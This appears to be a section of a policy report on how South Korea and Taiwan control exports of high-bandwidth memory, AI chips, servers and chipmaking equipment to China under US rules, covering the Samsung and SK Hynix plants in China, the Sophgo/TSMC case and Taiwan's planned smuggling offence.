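South Korea's main contribution to AI hardware is high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and SK Hynix made more than 80% of the world's supply in the second quarter of 2026. Both companies also make much of their ordinary memory in China, using American equipment. The US government can therefore restrict what they sell to Chinese customers and what they install in their own Chinese factories. South Korea has few rules of its own in either area.

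Memory chips are important to the South Korean economy. The country exported more than $15 billion of chips in August 2025, over a quarter of its exports that month, according to Oxford Analytica's *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers’ exports*. That figure excludes chips the two companies make in China.

### What HBM does for an AI chip

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a simple design, the processor has to read all of the model's parameters, the numbers fixed during training, from memory for every token. If the parameters take up 100 gigabytes, an Nvidia H200, whose memory delivers about 4,800 gigabytes a second, can write at most about 48 tokens a second for one user. With ordinary server memory delivering 500 gigabytes a second, the limit would be five. Faster arithmetic would not raise either limit.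 Operators can serve many users on each pass through the parameters, which makes better use of the processor but does not raise the limit for each user.

HBM is fast mainly because it has more data wires. A standard memory module has 64, while an HBM stack has 1,024, or 2,048 in the newest generation. To fit them in, the manufacturer stacks eight or more DRAM chips, connects them vertically through the silicon and places the stack a few millimetres from the processor.

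### The American rule of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS added HBM to its control list and gave exporters until 31 December to comply. BIS said that HBM provides the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need, and that such models could help with weapons development, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

The law firm Covington (2024) gives the threshold as a "memory bandwidth density" of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This is the stack's bandwidth divided by the area it covers, so a manufacturer cannot get under the limit by selling more, smaller stacks. The figures below are approximate.

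| Memory | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDR5 chip | 13 | 125 | 0.1 |
| HBM2 stack (2016) | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM3E stack (used in the H200) | 1,200 | 121 | 10 |

The gap between ordinary memory and HBM is so wide that the exact US export limit hardly matters. Every HBM stack in production when the US imposed the controls exceeded the limit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM and Semiconductor Equipment to China*.

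US export controls cover Korean memory through the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Samsung and SK Hynix use American tools to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in South Korea, so US law applies to HBM shipped from their Korean factories to Chinese companies. The law firm Thompson Hine describes an exception for certain HBM shipped to American-owned and some allied-owned companies in China.

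The control covers HBM sold on its own. Memory that a manufacturer has mounted beside a processor follows the rules for the processor, so Korean HBM could still enter China in the H20. Each H200 carries six stacks of HBM, so the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 held about 3.6 million stacks.

BIS also changed its definition of an advanced DRAM factory to cover HBM. The old definition used only the half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines, so a Chinese company could have made HBM by stacking less advanced chips without falling under the rule. The new definition covers DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, and BIS measures the density over the whole stack. A single 24-gigabit chip with an area of 121 square millimetres has a density of about 0.2, but a stack of eight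 has a density of about 1.6.

### Buying ahead of the rule

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected American restrictions, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. The four weeks between the announcement of the restrictions and the compliance date gave them a last chance to buy. Nobody has published a reliable count of the stockpile, which matters because HBM supply is one of the main limits on how many AI chips China can make.

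The Korean trade ministry played down the effect of the rule. Officials said that most of SK Hynix's HBM went to Nvidia and that Samsung sold China only some lower-specification products, according to Chiang and Chen's *South Korea downplays the impact of US' HBM export control*. The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China* put China's share of Samsung's HBM exports at about 20%.

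Korean chip exports to China then fell by 22.5% in January 2025 and by 31.8% in February, compared with a year earlier. Silicon UK's *South Korea Sees China Chip Exports Slump* attributed the fall mostly to the HBM rule. The rule can't explain the whole decline of about $3.5 billion over the two months, because worldwide HBM sales in 2024 were probably under $20 billion, or about $3 billion every two months, and most of that went to Nvidia's supply chain. Weak prices for ordinary memory probably explain more of the fall than the rule does, and purchases that Chinese buyers had brought forward would account for some of the rest.

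### Seoul's own list

South Korea does not appear to have adopted its own HBM control, and its trade ministry treated the US rule as a matter of compliance with foreign law. When the rule came out, the ministry opened a consultation desk for companies and said they could limit the damage by switching to export methods the US allowed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minimizing Impact on Korean Companies from US HBM Export Controls*.

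In September 2024 Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said that Korean companies should supply HBM to the United States and its allies rather than to China. He also urged Seoul to join new controls on quantum computing and chipmaking equipment (The Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*). Days earlier BIS had exempted countries with equivalent controls from some of its licence requirements but left South Korea off the list.

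Seoul has since expanded its export controls, but slowly. In July 2024 it had amended a decree so that it could control exports independently of international agreements, but it had not used this power by 2025 (Kim, Kim and Kim 2025, in *Sanctions 2025*). In December 2024, four days after the HBM rule, the trade ministry announced that it would add 21 technologies, including quantum computers, to the export control list (The Asia Business Daily, *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers*).

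In July 2026 the ministry proposed a larger revision, which it expected to take effect on 1 September. *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), by the Korean law firm BKL, describes the changes. South Korea's existing control on AI chips covered a processor only if it had a TPP of at least 6,000 and could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It would not have covered the H800, which Nvidia had slowed to 400 gigabytes a second for Chinese buyers. The revision drops the data-rate requirement, as BIS did almost three years earlier. It also adds chipmaking equipment similar to that on Japan's 2023 list, such as pellicles for EUV masks and tools for cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium films. BKL does not list HBM among the changes.

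South Korea has several possible reasons not to adopt its own HBM rule. American law already binds Samsung and SK Hynix, so a Korean rule would add little and would give Beijing a reason to blame Seoul for the restrictions. China has retaliated before, punishing Korean retailers and entertainment companies after South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system. South Korea may also stand to win business. In February 2025, reports by the Trade Security Management Institute, a Korean public body, suggested that the latest Japanese and Dutch controls might create opportunities for the country, according to The Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*.

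The drawback is that, without a Korean control on HBM, Korean customs officers have no obvious ground for stopping a shipment, and American investigators have to work in another country. In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that smugglers were increasingly packaging HBM with cheap processors that need no licence. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*, this makes the shipment look like a legal export. The buyers presumably want to recover the memory and use it with a better processor. A Korean control on HBM would not end this trade, but it would give Korean prosecutors grounds to charge the smugglers.

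### Three plants in China

The other American restrictions concern machines going into Korean-owned plants. Two of the plants make NAND flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off and which data centres use in solid-state drives. Manufacturers increase its capacity by stacking more layers of memory cells and etching narrow holes through all of them. More layers require deeper holes and usually new etching tools, for which the Korean plants rely heavily on Lam Research and Applied Materials. Both plants make chips above the 128-layer limit in the US rules, so they need permission for American equipment.

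| Plant | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's output of that product | Investment in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND, about 200 layers | 40% | 465 billion won (up 68%) |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | 40% | 581 billion won (up 102%) |
| Dalian | SK Hynix, through its unit Solidigm | NAND, 192 layers | 30% | 441 billion won (up 52%) |

The shares and investment figures come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*. Dalian's share of SK Hynix's NAND capacity is less certain than the other shares, because Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025) put it at only about a fifth.

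American restrictions have not made Samsung and SK Hynix less dependent on China. An SK Hynix executive told the Korea JoongAng Daily that China's share of the company's production had hardly changed. The two companies could not easily do without their Chinese factories during a shortage. Data centres have bought so much memory that even older products earn high margins, and Samsung does not expect a meaningful increase in its wafer capacity before 2028.

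### From a standing permission to yearly licences

The controls of October 2022 would have required American toolmakers to get a licence to supply these plants. BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix waivers within days. Both companies already had plants with validated end user status, which lets a foreign facility receive listed American goods without a licence for each shipment. In October 2023 BIS extended the waivers by updating the companies' entries on the list of validated end users. It said it had worked with the South Korean government to avoid harmful disruption to supply chains, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

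The programme dates from 2007. A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments approves each facility and decides which goods it may receive. The status does not expire each year, so a company can plan its purchases several years ahead.

On 29 August 2025, four days after President Trump hosted South Korea's president at the White House, BIS announced it was withdrawing validated end-user status from all three plants. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) took effect on 31 December. The notice still listed the Dalian plant as "Intel Semiconductor", although SK Hynix had finished buying it from Intel that year. BIS expected the change to lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year and estimated that each would take about half an hour to submit.

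The Commerce Department called the old arrangement a "Biden-era loophole". It said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing factories but did not intend to approve equipment that would expand capacity or upgrade technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said such loopholes put American companies at a disadvantage, since American chipmakers had no comparable freedom to equip plants in China.

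In December 2025 the department issued licences covering 2026, as Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reported. The one for Dalian limited the quantity of equipment. Production continued, but the companies now have to reapply every year, and the department can attach new conditions each time. In October 2026 it had not issued a licence for Dalian for 2027, according to a source quoted by The Standard, although a plant that needs a replacement etching tool in January has to order it long before then.

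For Korean companies, paperwork is a smaller burden than reorganizing their operations to comply with other countries' rules. AMRO (2026), a research body that monitors East Asian economies, found that the companies have had to set up parallel supply chains, separate engineering teams and different IT systems. It argues that the resulting delays matter most in fast-moving products such as HBM.

### The empty hall in Dalian

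SK Hynix agreed to buy Intel's flash memory business in 2020, took over the Dalian plant the following year and renamed the business Solidigm. It finished a second production hall in Dalian, Mod B, in 2023, but installed only some of the machines because flash prices had collapsed.

The market then recovered, and by October 2026 flash prices had risen sevenfold since mid-2023, according to a TechInsights analyst quoted by The Standard. An almost empty hall had become valuable. Korean news outlets had reported in the summer that equipment would arrive during 2026 and that Mod B would add 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, raising the site's capacity by half. But most of the equipment would need American licences, which Solidigm did not have.

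The Trump administration was meanwhile pressing SK Hynix to build factories in the United States. Solidigm planned to build two flash memory plants at Marcy in upstate New York for about $45 billion, and possibly $100 billion over time, but only if it received licences to equip Mod B. It argued that it needed revenue from Dalian to pay for the New York plants and that it had to develop more advanced flash memory in China to stay competitive.

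Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August. According to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*, Kessler repeated that the United States would not allow more American tools for upgrading or expanding the plant, but the department never formally refused the licence. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, said nothing would go ahead "without a green light from the White House".

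Approval had not been given by 3 December, when Solidigm told officials in New York that it was withdrawing and ended its option to lease the land. The governor's office said it was unfortunate that the administration "could not clear a path to support this investment". The licences had still not been granted the next day, according to The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York*. Solidigm says it is considering other locations around the world.

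The licences were probably not the only reason. A federal tax credit expires at the end of the year, and flash prices fell across all product lines in November. The research firm TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders. In October, SK Hynix had already postponed Solidigm's stock market listing, which would have raised money for an American factory. The falling market made both the New York plants and the extra output from Dalian less attractive, so even a licence in December might not have saved the project. But the company had set its condition while prices were still rising, and because of the delay it missed the best months to invest.

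There are arguments for Kessler's refusal. A hall full of American etching tools would have stayed in China for many years, beyond American control if relations broke down, and Chinese companies could have hired the Chinese engineers trained on them. Approving the tools in exchange for a factory in New York would also have shown foreign chipmakers that Washington would trade security rules for investment. But flash memory is much less critical to AI than processors or HBM, and SK Hynix was already running the same kind of machines next door.

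### Upgrades at Xi'an and Dalian, and YMTC

The rule against upgrades looks less strict in practice than on paper. Samsung is converting Xi'an from about 200 layers to 286 in a project called "Monami". According to a source in The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, it aims to process 5,000 wafers a month with the new technology in December 2026 and 40,000 a month in December 2027. SK Hynix wants to move from 192 layers to 240 or more at Dalian. One source said the company is already authorised to use up to 240 layers and may ask for permission to do research there on more than 300 layers.

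Samsung says its project complies with American rules and does not expand capacity. The capacity claim is true if capacity means the number of wafers. But a wafer with 286 layers holds up to 43% more data than one with 200, so the factory can make much more memory from the same number of wafers. Reuters could not establish which licences the two companies held, and BIS referred Reuters to its own 2025 statement. BIS may have quietly approved some upgrades, or the companies may be relying on machines they already had and on equipment from outside the United States.

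Some of that equipment could be Chinese. Samsung and SK Hynix have been testing Chinese tools in case Washington further restricts exports and maintenance, the Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026) reported, and the Chinese machines cost 20% to 30% less than Western ones. Chinese toolmakers would gain much more than the sales, because running their machines in a Samsung factory would show them what the world's largest memory maker expects. American controls are meant to deny them that experience.

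The plants' main competitor is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese flash memory maker that the United States put on its Entity List in 2022. The Straits Times cites the research firm Omdia for these shares of China's flash memory market.

| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YMTC | 28% | 38.5% |
| Samsung | 36% | 33.5% |
| SK Hynix | 20% | 17% |
| Others | 16% | 11% |

YMTC mostly sells chips with 160 or 232 layers, so it is roughly level with the Korean plants in China. It also makes a few chips with 294 layers and plans to go beyond 300. Outside China, SK Hynix sells 321-layer chips and Samsung has shown a prototype with more than 400.

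The table only partly supports Korean executives' claim that geopolitical tension has undermined their Chinese operations. The two companies together lost 5.5 percentage points of market share, but YMTC took almost as much from other suppliers, including some that have no factories in China and are unaffected by the licensing dispute. YMTC was growing anyway, helped by government support and Chinese customers who want a domestic supplier, and the restrictions made it harder for the Korean companies to respond.

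### Tariffs as pressure to build in America

Washington has other ways to press Samsung and SK Hynix. On 3 December 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative published the result of an investigation into South Korea under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties in response to unfair foreign practices. The office found that the country had "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing and proposed considering duties of up to 25% on Korean products, subject to exemptions and existing trade commitments. It noted that two Korean companies, evidently Samsung and SK Hynix, had more than 70% of the world's DRAM market and 51% of flash memory sales.

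A day later, at a groundbreaking ceremony for TSMC's expansion in Arizona, Trump warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. Lee Min-hyung (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, treats the two announcements as renewed pressure on the Korean companies to move production to the United States. SK Hynix is already building a $4 billion plant in Indiana, which should start mass production in the second half of 2029, but it will package HBM and will not replace the flash memory plants the company has just cancelled.

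The tariff threat is partly a bluff. In its trade deal with South Korea, the United States promised that its tariffs would treat the country no worse than its main competitors, according to Regfollower. Duties on chips would also miss most Korean memory, because the companies send much of it to China, Taiwan and Southeast Asia for assembly before it reaches American customers. HBM mostly goes to Taiwan, where TSMC mounts it beside the processor. AMRO expects much more harm if Washington extends the duties to finished electronics and displays. A tariff that reached HBM would raise costs for American AI companies, which have no way to replace more than 80% of the supply.

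Some Korean officials want to use that dependence. *미국발 AI 경쟁의 새로운 국면* (이, 2026), an analysis for the South Korean foreign ministry's economic security centre, argues that the country should make use of HBM's indispensable position and warns that tariffs could weaken the technology alliance that Washington says it wants. The advantage may not last. In August 2026 the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, called China's progress in making its own equipment and technology for advanced AI memory "truly chilling", according to MLex.

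### Korean policy or American licences

South Korea and the US are mostly bargaining under American rules rather than disagreeing over two export control policies. The Dutch government decides whether ASML can ship an immersion machine, so the US has to persuade it or threaten to override it. SK Hynix's factory in Dalian uses American machines, and the US Commerce Department issues the licence. The Korean government can lobby for SK Hynix, but Korean law doesn't determine whether the company gets the licence.

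Seoul complains that the American demands contradict each other. The administration wants Korean companies to spend tens of billions of dollars in the United States and threatens them with tariffs if they don't, but it also restricts their production in China, which would help pay for that investment. James Jungbok Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington is placing heavy burdens on companies whose cooperation it needs. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times made a similar point in November and urged the Koreans to resist. The argument may be right even though it suits Beijing, but SK Hynix also had a commercial reason to present Dalian and New York as a package, since it wanted to fill Mod B whether or not it built in America.

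The US government responds that it never promised unlimited growth in China. It has let existing factories keep running and apparently tolerated some upgrades, but it has not allowed new capacity. Congress seems to accept this distinction, because the MATCH Act has an exemption for existing foreign-owned plants.

Unlike the US, South Korea has no export control on HBM. This difference has little visible effect while the US rule of December 2024 stands, because Samsung cannot legally sell HBM stacks to Huawei without an American licence. If a US president relaxed the rule as part of a deal with Beijing, as Trump did with the H200, Japan and the Netherlands would still have their own control lists for the equipment they make, but South Korean companies could start selling HBM immediately.

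## Taiwan: contract chipmaking and AI servers

Like South Korea, Taiwan long relied on US law to control its most valuable exports. Until 2025, US regulations were the main legal obstacle to selling China TSMC's AI chips or the servers that Taiwanese companies build around them. Taiwan's government has since begun to write similar rules. By early December 2026 it had put Huawei and SMIC on its own blacklist and promised Washington much more extensive controls, but sending an Nvidia server to China was still not in itself a crime in Taiwan.

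### How TSMC stopped supplying Huawei

In 2019 Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, after Apple, and accounted for about 14% of its revenue. TSMC made Huawei's phone processors and its first large AI processor, the Ascend 910. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could keep supplying it because the American content of a Taiwanese wafer was below the 25% de minimis threshold and the foreign direct product rule of the time barely applied to commercial chips.

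On 15 May 2020 BIS rewrote that rule to require an American licence for any chip designed by Huawei or its listed affiliates if the plant making it used certain American equipment, as TSMC's plants did. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and had until 14 September to ship the wafers already in production. In August BIS extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so Huawei could not buy phone processors from a Taiwanese designer such as MediaTek without a licence.

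Losing Huawei as a customer hurt TSMC very little. Its revenue rose by about 31% in dollar terms in 2020 because other customers quickly took up the capacity. Taiwan's government did not need to pass a law or refuse a licence, and it did neither. Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University, argues in *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal* (2026) that cooperation on chips has depended too much on one company obeying American rules, with no lasting framework between the two governments.

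### Sophgo's order

Huawei turned to SMIC for its next AI processor, the Ascend 910B. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took one apart and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo had ordered a chip that matched the one in Huawei's processor, but it denied doing any business with Huawei.

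A foundry receives a file describing each layer of the chip, so it knows the chip's size and roughly how many transistors it has, but not necessarily what the customer will do with it. From late 2023, however, a processor as powerful as the 910B needed an American licence even if Sophgo wanted it for its own use, because Sophgo is a Chinese company. So TSMC's checks evidently failed, whatever Sophgo had told it.

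The think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, and Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, put the number at nearly three million. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so two million would be enough for a million 910Cs, each with about four-fifths of the TPP of an Nvidia H200. On paper, that is more computing power than all the H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong. Huawei would have lost some dies in packaging, and it also needed high-bandwidth memory for every processor. Even so, this failure at a Taiwanese foundry probably gave China more AI computing power than any gap in Taiwan's own law.

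### What a foundry has to check

In November 2024 BIS ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made on its 7-nanometre or newer processes. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued a general rule for foundries and packaging companies. Under the rule, BIS now presumes that any logic chip made with 16-nanometre or newer technology is a restricted data-centre processor, and the manufacturer needs a licence to ship it unless it can show otherwise.

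The presumption falls away if the customer is a chip designer that BIS has approved by name, or one based in Taiwan or an allied country that meets certain conditions. It also falls away if the company that packages the chip confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That company must be either the foundry itself, packaging the chip outside China, or a packaging company on BIS's approved list. The count covers the whole package, so a customer cannot get around the limit by ordering several small pieces of silicon and having them joined later.

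The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the chip's area by the transistor density of the process. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a chip reaches the 30 billion limit at about 330 square millimetres. The silicon in the Ascend 910B covers about 665 square millimetres, twice that area. A phone processor of 100 square millimetres made on a 3-nanometre process has about 20 billion transistors, so it passes.

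The November 2026 rule that limits remote access to AI chips also narrowed these exemptions. Approved foundries and packaging companies could previously ship without a licence, but they now need one if the chip's designer is in China or in one of the five countries, including Singapore, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Taiwan's economics ministry explained the change in *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026), an article on the United Daily News group's website, 聯合新聞網. The change should make it harder for a Chinese company to repeat the Sophgo order through a subsidiary in Singapore, but a front company in a country that BIS trusts more remains a risk.

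The ministry says the American customers who place the orders will apply for the licences, since Taiwanese companies only build what others have designed. That describes Nvidia's business well, but an order from a Singaporean designer involves no American customer who could apply.

### Taiwan's lists of goods, companies and technologies

Taiwan has its own export control system, which it built mainly to stop the spread of weapons. The economics ministry keeps a list of "strategic high-tech commodities" that need an export licence, and revises it each year. According to 聯合新聞網's *經濟部：先進半導體設備等18項高科技產品納出口管制*, the February 2026 revision added 18 items, including quantum computers and scanning electron microscopes, the latter 17 months after Japan. The ministry stressed that listed goods can still be exported, and that it issues a licence once it is satisfied that the sale poses no risk of weapons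 proliferation.

A second list names organisations and people that Taiwanese companies need government permission to do business with. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, after the US had listed Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. TSMC had already stopped selling to Huawei in 2020, so the addition mattered more for smaller companies, such as the Taiwanese builders and materials suppliers that Bloomberg found working on Huawei-linked chip plants in 2023. By November 2026 Taiwan's list had more than 11,660 entries.

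Taiwan protects know-how more strictly than goods. The National Science and Technology Council's list of core technologies includes chipmaking processes of 14 nanometres or less and advanced packaging such as TSMC's CoWoS, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026). In April 2026 a court sentenced an engineer at Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data.

Companies also need approval to build plants abroad. Since late 2025 officials have described an "N-2" principle, under which an overseas plant should be at least two generations behind the newest one at home. TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan, and its Arizona plant began with 4-nanometre ones. Its main plant in China, in Nanjing, is much further behind, making about 20,000 wafers a month of 16- and 28-nanometre chips.

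These limits apply to the United States as well as to China. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their factories helps protect the island from invasion, an idea they call the silicon shield, and they worry about TSMC's expansion in Arizona. In February 2026 the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), said it would propose a law to limit the size of overseas chip plants and require the legislature's approval for exports of advanced chip technology (Wang and Shih, 2026, *KMT to propose legislative oversight for advanced chip technology exports*). The US government wants Taiwan to keep its technology away from China and bring more of it to Arizona, and the KMT's bill would make the move to Arizona harder.

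### A prison sentence for Iran, a fine for China

Under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, exporting strategic goods to a "restricted area" without a licence can bring up to five years in prison. Exporting them elsewhere without a licence brings only an administrative fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million (about $1,850 to $92,500). Taiwan has six restricted areas. The restriction covers more than 10,000 products for Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. It covers 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment for China, including lithography and etching machines, as the Taiwanese news site NOWnews (2026) reported from a July hearing.

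| What someone sends without permission | Most severe penalty under the Foreign Trade Act |
|---|---|
| Any of over 10,000 listed products to Iran or North Korea | Five years in prison |
| One of 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment to China | Five years in prison |
| Other listed goods to China | Fine of NT$3 million |
| AI chips and servers to China, under the ministry's plan | Five years in prison |
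| AI chips and servers to China, under a bill from ruling-party lawmakers | Ten years in prison and a fine of NT$10 million |

Lai Chung-chiang, who leads the campaign group Economic Democracy Union, says that President Chen Shui-bian's government treated China as a restricted area. President Ma Ying-jeou of the KMT, who wanted closer economic ties with Beijing, took it off the list of restricted areas except for the 12 kinds of equipment. The head of Taiwan's trade administration has said that the controls on those 12 items were meant to protect Taiwanese industry's competitive advantage, which explains why they are all machines. Taiwan was willing to sell chips to Chinese factories, which put them into products for export to America, but did not want China to learn to make advanced chips.

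Lin told a legislative hearing on 2 November that the list of goods did not include 3A090, the American control number for AI chips, and that Russia was not on the list of restricted areas. Lai complained that under the act, people can go to prison for smuggling chips to Iran but commit no crime by smuggling them to China, where the army could use them in missiles aimed at Taiwan.

### The Super Micro cases

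Super Micro is an American company that builds servers with Nvidia's processors and has a large operation in Taiwan. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three people connected with it, one of them a Taiwanese national in its Taiwan office, with smuggling $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

In May, acting on a tip-off, Taiwanese prosecutors in the port city of Keelung detained three people suspected of entering false information on export papers to get Nvidia servers to China, Hong Kong and Macau. These were Taiwan's first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The charge was falsifying documents, since the export itself was not a crime. The authorities suspected that at least one batch of servers had already reached Hong Kong through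 Japan, but their press release did not mention Japan.

In August the Keelung prosecutors indicted senior managers at Taiwanese firms and the Taiwan branches of international companies over alleged illegal exports of Nvidia servers to China. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight defendants. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports nine, including staff of Nvidia and Super Micro. If each of the 130 servers held the usual eight processors, the shipment had about 1,040 B300s, nearly five times the computing power that a foreign data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without an American licence.

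Forgery is an awkward substitute for an export offence because prosecutors have to find a false document and show who was responsible for it. An exporter who truthfully declared an AI server bound for Shenzhen would have broken American law but forged nothing. The maximum fine under the Foreign Trade Act is also tiny compared with the sums in these cases. The servers in the American case were worth $2.5 billion, about 27,000 times the maximum fine. Lin compared the two figures at the hearing and suggested linking fines to the value of the goods.

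### What Taiwan promised in the trade agreement

On 12 February 2026 Taiwan and the United States signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. Because the two have no formal diplomatic relations, their unofficial representative offices were the parties. Most of it concerns tariffs, farm products and American cars, but one article deals with export controls. Taiwan agreed to:

- adopt further measures to keep advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and advanced computing products from reaching China, Russia, Iran and North Korea
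- align its export rules with American ones, particularly the foreign direct product rule for chips
- set up effective criminal and administrative enforcement
- reform its law so that it can control unlisted goods on national security grounds, and control intangible technology, such as know-how that someone passes on by email
- cooperate in restricting Taiwanese companies' dealings with organisations on the US Entity List and Treasury sanctions lists

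Lin writes that these commitments have no parallel in any other American trade agreement. But the agreement sets no date for the new rules and no performance threshold for chips, and it commits Taiwan only to cooperate and consult on the Entity List, not to adopt it. In return, Taiwan gets a 15% US tariff that includes the ordinary duty, instead of the earlier 20% on top of it. The agreement also allows Washington to consider Taiwan's cooperation when administering US export controls.

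The agreement is not in force because the government has not yet submitted it to Taiwan's legislature, which must review it first. Within two weeks of the signing, a US court decision removed the legal basis for the tariffs the agreement was meant to reduce. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, then said the government would wait for Washington to work out a replacement. In late November the US government proposed a 15% rate for Taiwan under Section 301 of the Trade Act, the lowest of the proposed rates, but that procedure runs into early 2027. Cheng said the agreement would go to the legislature once the rate was final, according to the news site Newtalk (2026). The KMT and a smaller ally hold a majority there, so approval isn't certain.

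### The planned offence

The economics ministry does not have to wait for the agreement, because the Foreign Trade Act already lets it decide which goods and destinations to restrict. In an interview on 12 October, the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its controlled goods, but he did not say when. Sending them to China would then be a crime, he said, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that the sentence would be up to five years in prison. Officials want to begin with advanced chips and computing equipment and deal with machine tools later.

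The plan has moved slowly. Kung said in June that his ministry had started work. In September he said it was more or less ready, but that the national security agencies were coordinating the decision. On 6 December the ministry was still "studying" how to widen its controls and consulting companies, NOWnews reported. Several ministries have to agree, including the one that runs customs, and the science council has to decide which chips count as advanced.

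Some lawmakers in the ruling Democratic Progressive Party want to go further. Chung Chia-pin and his colleagues have proposed a bill with prison terms of up to ten years and fines of NT$5 million to NT$10 million (about $150,000 to $310,000). It would cover chips, chipmaking materials, components and equipment, including goods that reach China through a third country. The ministry says it respects the proposal but seems to prefer its existing powers, which it can adjust without another vote.

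The clause on third countries could cause conflict with the US government. Nvidia's H200s for China travel from Taiwan through an American laboratory. Under the lawmakers' bill, a Taiwanese company that knowingly took part in such a shipment might need Taiwan's permission for a sale the US had already licensed. The ministry could solve this by granting permission automatically, but Taiwan would then have to decide whether to follow the US when it loosens export controls as well as when it tightens them.

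The ministry has not explained how it will follow the foreign direct product rule either. Taiwan could copy the rule literally and claim control over goods that foreign factories make with Taiwanese technology, which would be a big step for a government that few others formally recognise. More probably, it will add the chips that the American rule covers to its own control list and punish unlicensed exports from Taiwan. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) describes the aim as keeping Taiwan from becoming a loophole for goods bound for China, which the second approach would do.

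The practical change would be small for TSMC, because it already has to obey the American rule. The change would matter most for traders and small server companies. They have little business in the United States, and Taiwanese prosecutors could question them more easily than American investigators can.

### Why Taiwan is tightening, and why slowly

American tariffs give Taiwan a strong reason to cooperate with US export controls. According to Reuters, the US trade deficit with Taiwan reached $126.9 billion in the first 11 months of 2025, up from $73.7 billion in all of 2024, largely because of AI chips. That makes Taiwan an obvious target for an administration that dislikes deficits, and Taiwan depends on it for weapons. President Lai Ching-te promised in 2025 to address American concerns about export controls. His government also has its own reason to keep powerful processors from China's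 army, which may one day attack the island.

Companies also have an interest in clear rules. After the US charges in March, an economics ministry official warned that server makers might need to check their customers much more strictly, so that one offender did not damage trust in the whole supply chain. After the November US rule, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte put some orders from Southeast Asia on hold while it waited for licences. The region accounts for 20% to 25% of its server business. A good compliance record in Taiwan might persuade BIS to trust Taiwanese exporters more, but BIS is not obliged to do so.

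But Taiwan's economy depends heavily on this industry. Chips and AI servers have made its stock market the fifth largest in the world, and chips and electronic components make up more than 80% of its exports to China and Hong Kong. The planned controls would cover only a small part of that trade. Liu Meng-chun, an economist at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, expects them to apply to advanced chips, which he puts at about a quarter of all chip types, and to exclude older ones because China already makes its own.

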